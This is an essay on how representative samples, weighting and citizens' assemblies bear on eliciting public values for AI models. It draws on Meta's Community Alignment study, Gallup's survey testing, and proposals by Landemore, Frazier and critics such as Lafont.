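Researchers at Meta studied a few countries in depth rather than many. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which together have about a quarter of the world's people. None is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

In the first of the project's two parts, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people across the five countries to match each national population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, chosen at random from 60, and picked the best of four replies. The researchers had prepared three of the replies to express different values. A person grieving for a relative, for example, might receive a religious answer, a secular one or a balance of the two.

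The replies varied along two dimensions known from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing personal freedom. People in every country were spread widely over both. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered.

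The usual way of collecting preference data would hide much of this variety. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. When they asked one model to write four replies that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. If a project recruits thousands of religious Indians but shows them four secular replies, it can't learn whether they would prefer a religious one.

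The researchers then used the improved method to collect the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so a developer can see how opinions on them differ. In 44% of cases, annotators also explained their choice in words.

*PLURAL* (2026), a newer collection of preferences from several countries, uses PRISM as a baseline and criticises it for leaning heavily towards the West. *PLURAL* kept only the Community Alignment conversations that participants had started themselves, because those participants had been told to raise something important to them. The other conversations began with prewritten prompts, which may reflect the concerns of whoever wrote them.

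The project's strongest evidence is about differences within countries, because each national sample was large. The evidence about India is weaker than the word "representative" suggests. YouGov usually recruits from online panels, and matching on education does not make Indians who are online the same as those who are offline. Indian participants could read the replies in Hindi or English, but fewer than half of Indians speak Hindi as their first language.

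### Translation, response styles and interfaces

People in two countries can give different answers because they hold different views or because they answered different questions, most obviously when translation changes the wording. The usual check is back-translation. One translator puts a question into the new language, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and the organiser compares the two versions. This catches changes of meaning but can miss a stiff or rude tone. Tone matters a great deal in preference data because an annotator may reject a chatbot's reply merely for reading awkwardly. Researchers can test whether language affects the answers by randomly assigning bilingual people to one language or the other. If the two groups prefer different replies, the language has changed the result.

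Survey questions may also assume knowledge that people lack. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, and Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes how it tested the questions. Interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to explain how they understood each question and arrived at an answer. An abstract definition of AI confused people, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. Gallup therefore defined AI through common uses and named tools familiar in each country. It also decided to ask first whether people had heard of AI, and to skip the questions on use and attitudes if they had not.

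In the interviews, many people also refused to choose when asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup therefore replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. The tests averaged 12 people per country, so they could expose confusing questions but not prove that the final ones work in 140 countries. Gallup plans to check this as the answers come in.

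Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the subject. Some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, and the habit is more common in some countries than in others. Researchers can detect it by asking for opinions on a statement and its opposite. Suppose a share a of people agree with everything, and a share s of the rest support a rule:

agree with the rule = a + (1 − a) × s

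agree with the opposite = a + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The two lines add up to 1 + a. If 60% agree that chatbots should refuse medical questions and 60% agree that they should answer them, the total is 120%, so a is 20% and s is 50%. An organiser who asked only the first question would have reported a 60% majority for refusal. The correction assumes that habitual agreers hold the same mix of views as everyone else.

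Some people prefer the ends of a rating scale, and others avoid them. In OpenAI's CoVal data, participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, so someone who writes 10 for anything important moves the average more than someone who feels equally strongly and writes 6. If these habits differ between countries, one country's views will count for more. To check for this, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same short description of an imaginary chatbot as well. If people in one country give a real chatbot 8 and the imaginary one 7, while people in another give them 6 and 5, the two-point difference between the countries probably reflects how they use the scale. Rankings avoid the problem, but they don't measure how strongly people feel.

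When several questions measure one attitude, researchers can also check whether the answers correlate in the same way in every country. Suppose three questions measure trust in chatbots. If people who score high on the first two also score high on the third in France but not in India, the third question probably means something else in India, and researchers should not compare the two countries' averages on it.

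Software also introduces distortions. In Global Dialogues, people write in one of seven languages and the platform translates their statements live for everyone else. A good idea that is translated badly may get fewer votes, which would look like disagreement. Speech tools could make it easier to include people who can't type easily, but OpenAI reports that one of its grant teams, Rappler, had trouble transcribing discussions in the Philippines because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

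Models can also express different values in different languages. The Meta researchers found that models leaned less strongly towards secular and individual values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some moved towards traditional values in Hindi. If Indians and Americans each chat to a model in their own language and rate it differently, this may be because the people differ or because the replies do. Showing both groups professional translations of the same replies, as the researchers did in their survey, removes the second explanation.

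Organisers can also start from local questions instead of translating foreign ones. For the Samiksha project, CIP worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work. Karya's workers wrote and judged questions on subjects such as farming and health, producing more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages. The workers were not a sample of the Indian public, and the questions can't be compared directly with those from other countries, but the local questions are better than translated ones for finding where a model fails Indian users.

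### How countries add up to a global average

Even perfect national samples do not produce a single global figure. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people in each of Meta's five countries whether a chatbot should answer questions about grief in religious terms. The percentages are invented, and the populations are rounded.

| Country | Population, in millions | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,450 | 70% |
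| United States | 345 | 40% |
| Brazil | 212 | 60% |
| France | 68 | 30% |
| Italy | 59 | 35% |

The answer depends on how the researchers combine the countries.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Count every country equally | 47% in favour |
| Count every person equally | 62% in favour |
| Weight countries by the square root of population | 55% in favour |
| Count every person equally, but leave out India | 45% in favour |
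| Count the countries with a majority in favour | 2 of 5 |

Hadfield and Konya count every person equally in their main index, but note that a survey on AI governance might instead weight countries by their AI capability or regulatory influence. They propose a second index for planning samples, which uses the square-root rule to give small groups more places than they would get in proportion to their population.

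Weighting also reduces precision. If a panel has 1,000 people from each of five countries and their answers are weighted by population, the 5,000 answers are only about as precise as 2,000 equally weighted ones, because India's 1,000 carry two-thirds of the weight.

A developer who pools all the comparisons for training also chooses how to weight countries, perhaps without noticing. After filtering, the Community Alignment data used for *PLURAL* had 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. India has nearly seven times Brazil's population but only 1.7 times as many rows, so training a model on both sets without weights would give each Brazilian about four times the influence of each Indian. If organisers publish each country's results separately, readers can apply different weights.

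### What an English-reading online sample can show

Many international AI projects use the cheapest design, an online sample of people who read English. OpenAI's survey in 19 countries did this, though participants could explain their choices in their native language.

Such a sample can't estimate public opinion in the countries its members come from. In India's 2011 census, about one person in ten reported speaking English. If 70% of a perfect sample of that tenth supported a rule, support among all Indians could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. English readers in India also tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than other Indians, so there is good reason to expect their views to differ. The national samples can also be too small. About a third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, and the other 18 countries had an average of 37 each. Even if those 37 were chosen at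 random, the margin of error for one country would be 16 points.

The sample also can't show that people around the world agree. English readers who work online may have a similar education, use the same websites and share an interest in technology that others in their countries don't have, and online recruits are often more optimistic about AI. These similarities may explain why they agree.

Disagreement in such a similar group is more informative than agreement. If its members are split over whether a chatbot should write erotica, the wider public is unlikely to be unanimous, and that rule needs more careful consultation. Participants can also spot mistakes, such as a reply that gets Kenyan law wrong. The organiser can compare two versions of a model by assigning participants to them at random, though if English readers prefer one version, people who use the model in Swahili may prefer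 the other.

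## What does representativeness secure, and what does it leave open?

How closely a developer should follow a panel depends on why the developer consulted it, even if the panel perfectly matches its target population. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Representativeness serves a different purpose in each.

### Three roles for annotators

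On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A designer who thinks an annotator got a case wrong is free to overrule them. The annotators don't need to be representative, and those who differ from the designers may do the job worse. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

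On the evidence model, annotators tell designers something the designers didn't know, so it would be irrational to ignore them. A proportional sample is the obvious choice when a developer wants to know what the public thinks, because representativeness makes the results accurate. To check whether a medical answer is correct, the developer needs people who know the subject.

A panel meant to find harms needs to be diverse rather than representative. Suppose only members of a group making up 2% of the public can spot a particular harm, and half of them would. A random panel of 100 would miss it about 37% of the time, while ten people recruited from the group would miss it about 0.1% of the time.

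On the authority model, annotators give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are. Like a legislature, they can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have this standing, but thinks a group might if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. The selection matters because nobody voted for the group, so its only credential is how its members were chosen.

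The table applies these roles to particular questions. All the examples are Coyne's except the one about harm.

| What annotators provide | Whom to choose | What would defeat the purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Letting annotators define the terms for themselves | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
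| Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Sacrificing knowledge for demographic balance | Is this dose of a medicine correct? |
| Evidence of harm | A wide range of people, including those at risk | Averaging away the answers of the few who see the harm | Would this joke hurt the people it describes? |
| Evidence of a community's standards | A proportional sample | Removing people who disagree with the designers | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
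| Authority | A random, representative group | Overruling the group when the designers disagree | Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? |

The last example is debatable. Coyne assigns it to authority because a refusal to answer affects democratic debate, even though the question has a factual answer. A panel could reasonably decide whether a chatbot should comment on politics at all, but its vote can't change who won an election. If a majority voted for refusal, the chatbot would also withhold a settled fact from users who asked for it.

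By Coyne's conditions, existing panels have had little authority. OpenAI treated its survey on the Model Spec as evidence of opinion, and its staff decided which results to adopt. Sana and colleagues weighted PRISM's ratings to match the US public, but the raters, many of them outside the United States, had been scoring replies for a research dataset. Weighting may make such ratings better evidence of American opinion, but it can't make them decisions by Americans.

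### The case for authority

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) separates representatives whom people have authorised, or can hold to account, from descriptive representatives, who represent people by resembling them. Pitkin was wary of relying on descriptive representation because it draws attention to who sits in a body and away from what the body does, and people can't be held to account for their characteristics, only for their actions.

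Jane Mansbridge conditionally defended descriptive representation in a 1999 article on whether Black people should represent Black people and women represent women. She argued that resemblance matters most where a group distrusts the people who usually speak for it, and where its interests are "uncrystallised", meaning the issue is too new for candidates to have taken clear positions. AI fits the second condition well. Hardly any politicians have been elected on their views about how a chatbot should talk to a grieving user, so they have no mandate on the question. Someone who shares the public's circumstances may be better placed to react as the public would.

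Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, favors choosing representatives by lot because it gives willing people a similar chance of power without requiring money, connections or a taste for campaigning, and brings together people who approach problems differently. In her latest book she argues that elections are beyond repair and that citizens should rule directly. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation, objects that she would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it".

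That dispute is about replacing elected parliaments. The case for a panel on AI is easier to make, because the panel would take power from people nobody elected. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, makes this point about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits. Coyne thinks leaving such decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. Where reasonable people disagree and no expert knowledge settles the question, a lottery among those affected seems fairer than leaving it to whoever works at the company.

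A panel's conclusions can also have authority and be evidence of the right answer. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because jurors are chosen at random and because juries tend to find the truth.

### A world assembly and a council of 100

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a worldwide consultation in three stages. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would first ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. People around the world would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

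Landemore accepts that the early stages might be unrepresentative and that their legitimacy would be limited. She argues that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the documents. But women gained the vote and could then change the rules through the same institutions as men. People left out of a chatbot consultation would need some comparable way to reopen the result, so her argument depends on the slower stages.

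In September, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, called for an assembly to help slow the development of the most advanced models (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore 2026). They compare the race to build these models to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and chases a hare only after losing faith in the others.

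Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two AI companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company then does better by slowing down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Anything that raises confidence past that point can end the race without force.

Landemore and Tang say that such confidence requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, but the companies would engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so this would do little to reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore call for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

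The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government would prefer a lasting lead to a shared slowdown, it will race even if it is certain its rival has stopped, and no witness will change its mind. Representativeness may also make the assembly less credible. An assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to world population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States, and Washington might well reject its verdict. Ordinary citizens can't inspect a model, so they would depend on the evaluators for the facts.

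Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, randomly chosen and representative of the country, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The Council would choose three AI constitutions, and companies would have to train their models on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. Companies that didn't want such contracts could ignore the Council, but Frazier expects few to do so and expects other large customers to come to prefer the same standard.

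The Council would not draft constitutions but select from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would analyse the submissions, test models trained on them, and reconvene the Council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

Frazier's plan gives the panel's decisions real consequences, which the consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic largely lacked. But a panel of 100 is small enough for chance to matter. If 55% of Americans preferred one constitution to another, a simple random sample of 100 would have a majority for it about 82% of the time and a majority against it about 13% of the time. Two successive councils would have opposite majorities about 22% of the time, even if public opinion hadn't changed. Later councils could amend or replace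 the constitutions, so companies might have to retrain their models because of who happened to be selected.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports citizens' panels but opposes giving them the power to decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that such power would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. She starts from the idea that people govern themselves only if they can see themselves as authors of the rules they live under.

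A panel chosen by lot may resemble the public at first, but its members become less representative as they hear evidence and change their minds. Members of the Belgian panel came to trust AI more after sessions that the rest of the country didn't attend. Belgians who still distrusted AI couldn't tell whether the same evidence would have persuaded them. If the panel's conclusions had been binding, they would have had to accept a decision made by people they hadn't chosen and couldn't remove.

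In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont argues that any theory that expects blind deference of citizens has given up the ideal of self-government. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) separates political, reflective and informational deference. The distinction matters because relying on other people's information is part of ordinary life, and is a much smaller surrender than having no control over their decisions.

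She also compares the idea that panel members are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. If a leader claims to speak for the people because he is one of them, those who disagree have no way to contradict him. The same objection applies to a panel that claims authority because it resembles the public.

One reply is that people usually have reasons for deferring to others. Passengers on a sinking ship follow the captain because they understand why an orderly evacuation matters, and patients follow a doctor who is probably right. A panel that publishes its evidence, arguments and votes gives outsiders similar grounds for trust. But panel members lack the expertise of a captain or doctor, so the comparison works only if outsiders can check how the panel reached its view.

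Other replies try to involve more of the public. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of responses to Lafont's book of that name, describes three. Mark Warren would hold many panels, so that people could follow the ones they cared about and knowingly trust the rest. James Fishkin suggests a national holiday on which many panels discuss the same issue. Ronald van Crombrugge would combine citizens' petitions, panels, public consultation and parliamentary debate, much as the Brussels region has begun to do.

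For AI, the most persuasive reply to Lafont's objection is that it applies with more force to the company staff who now write the rules than to a panel. The public didn't choose these staff, can't remove them and rarely hears from them. The comparison shows that a panel would be an improvement, but not that it would have authority over the public.

Lafont herself proposes a more limited role for panels. In passages from her book reproduced in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she argues that a panel whose considered opinion differs from the majority's could help minorities challenge that majority. Its conclusions would start a public debate rather than settle it. The institution that Patel and Wilson envisage in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) comes closer to this role than a closed meeting of 100 people would,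 because it would educate and activate millions.

If Frazier's Council bound only companies that wanted federal contracts, and Congress could change the rules, the public would keep the final say. Lafont's objection would be much stronger against an assembly whose decisions no elected body could reverse.

### Groups that always lose

A group that makes up 2% of the public has at most one member on about 40% of random panels of 100. A quota can guarantee it two seats, but two votes rarely decide the outcome. Suppose the group's two members support a proposal that needs 51 votes, and the other 98 members are each equally likely to vote either way. The two votes would change the result about 16% of the time. If each of the others has only a 40% chance of supporting the proposal, the figure falls below 2%.

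Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning others. People who side with different groups on different questions have that chance. A religious minority that disagrees with almost everyone else about family life, blasphemy and death may lose on all three, and would lose the same votes on a perfectly representative panel. Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean failing to take minority preferences into account when doing so is ethically important.

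The consensus formula that Anthropic's organisers used does little to protect a group this small. Suppose 85% of each of two equal opinion groups supports a statement, and the 2% minority, all in one group, then turns unanimously against it. The score drops only from 0.72 to 0.69, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

A developer could instead give the minority a veto on the questions that affect it most, but a veto would also protect a small group that wanted a chatbot to insult its neighbours. The developer has to decide which minorities deserve protection and on which subjects, and population shares provide no information about that.

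Under Frazier's plan for three constitutions, two equally representative Councils could leave minorities different amounts of room, depending on their voting rules. If a Council held a separate majority vote for each constitution, 51 members could choose all three. If each member had a single vote and the three most popular texts won, any 26 members who voted together could secure one.

### What the organiser still controls

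The wording of the question, the choice of experts and the rules for counting votes have shaped the results of real panels. An organiser could sometimes choose the winner without changing any votes. Suppose a council of 100 has to pick one of three constitutions, and its members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
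| 32 | C | A | B |

Constitution A beats B by 67 votes to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. If the council votes on two of them and then puts the winner against the third, the third will always win. The person who sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, however well the council matches the public.

Coyne answers that designers can set up a process and then keep their distance, as governments do with independent agencies. That protects the annotators' judgements from interference, but the designers would still have chosen the agenda. Frazier's route for public submissions weakens this control a little. However, an organised campaign can gather 100,000 signatures far more easily than scattered individuals can, and experts from government and industry would still write the Council's training materials.

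### When the public is uninformed or unjust

Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. The poll is useful evidence of opinion, but people can want safeguards without knowing which ones would work. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, cautions that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals.

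Adding people to a panel makes its majority more accurate only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge a factual question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. So if a shared misconception makes the members of a representative panel more likely to be wrong than right, their majority will be right less often than a single member chosen at random.

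Deliberation can give a panel missing information more easily than it can correct the panel's unjust views. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people. A chatbot that followed the views of a representative panel of that time would have advised interracial couples against marrying. Lafont hopes panels can prompt people to reconsider popular but unjust views, because panels include marginalised people who would otherwise go unheard. This may sometimes happen, but the same panel could as easily confirm the prejudice.

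An organiser who wants to prevent this has to stop the panel from deciding some questions, such as equal treatment. Coyne allows for such limits when he says that annotators may define "harmful" for themselves only if the result is still a reasonable view of harm. The limits need a separate justification, such as human rights, because a panel's resemblance to the public can't justify them.

### Participation as cover

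Some critics think consultations mainly benefit the organisations that run them. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data already participate in AI, usually without recognition, and a brief consultation does not give them power. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly warn that institutions can co-opt participation and that including people is not the same as empowering them.

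Petit and Oleart made this charge against two European panels on technology. Coyne describes the corresponding risk in AI training and links it to what other philosophers call "agency laundering". A company could announce that independent annotators decided how its model should behave, but screen them for agreement with its staff or overrule them. If the model then causes harm, the annotators appear partly responsible, although the company kept nearly all the control.

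Landemore criticises companies for stopping at the pilot stage. OpenAI's grant programme drew nearly 1,000 applicants, but in her view it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support. She also criticises Anthropic, which had already shown that public input could work, for having a small internal team write the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts. Neither example proves that the consultations were insincere, since a pilot can be a genuine experiment and still improve a company's reputation more than it changes the company's decisions.

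Intentions are hard to prove, so a more useful test is whether any answer from the panel could have changed the decision. A company can show this by committing to how it will respond before it knows the result.

| Suspicion | Commitment that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The company has already decided | Before recruiting, publish what the panel will decide and which outcomes safety or the law rules out |
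| The company will steer the discussion | Let an outside body write the question and choose the experts and the voting rule |
| The company will drop awkward results | Adopt each result by a set date, except those ruled out in advance |
| The company will quietly reverse the decision later | Keep it for a fixed period and consult a new panel before changing it |
| The company will blame the panel for harm | Accept responsibility for the model whatever the panel decided |

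Many participants in OpenAI's survey wanted it to allow tailored political messages, but the company refused. If it had ruled these messages out before the survey, participants would have known the limits of their influence and could have criticised those limits. The timing matters because even a sound reason looks like an excuse when a company gives it afterwards.

A promise is still weak if the company can withdraw it. Frazier's plan would use government contracts to give companies a financial reason to comply. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which makes violations more damaging to a government's reputation. She would also exclude those who refused to take part from joint safety research and favourable access to computing power. Such contracts and sanctions need support from governments, which have their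 own reasons to race to develop AI.

Assemblies can also limit decisions that companies or officials have to make quickly. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. But an assembly that has disbanded can't check whether anyone followed its decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for paying more attention to lasting democratic publics than to groups that meet once. Unions, campaign groups and journalists could monitor a company's commitments for years, although nobody chose them to be representative.

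Binding commitments also cover only the decisions a company is willing to hand over. A company that lets a panel decide its chatbot's tone, but keeps decisions about safety, military customers and the pace of development to itself, could honour every promise in the table while giving up very little power.
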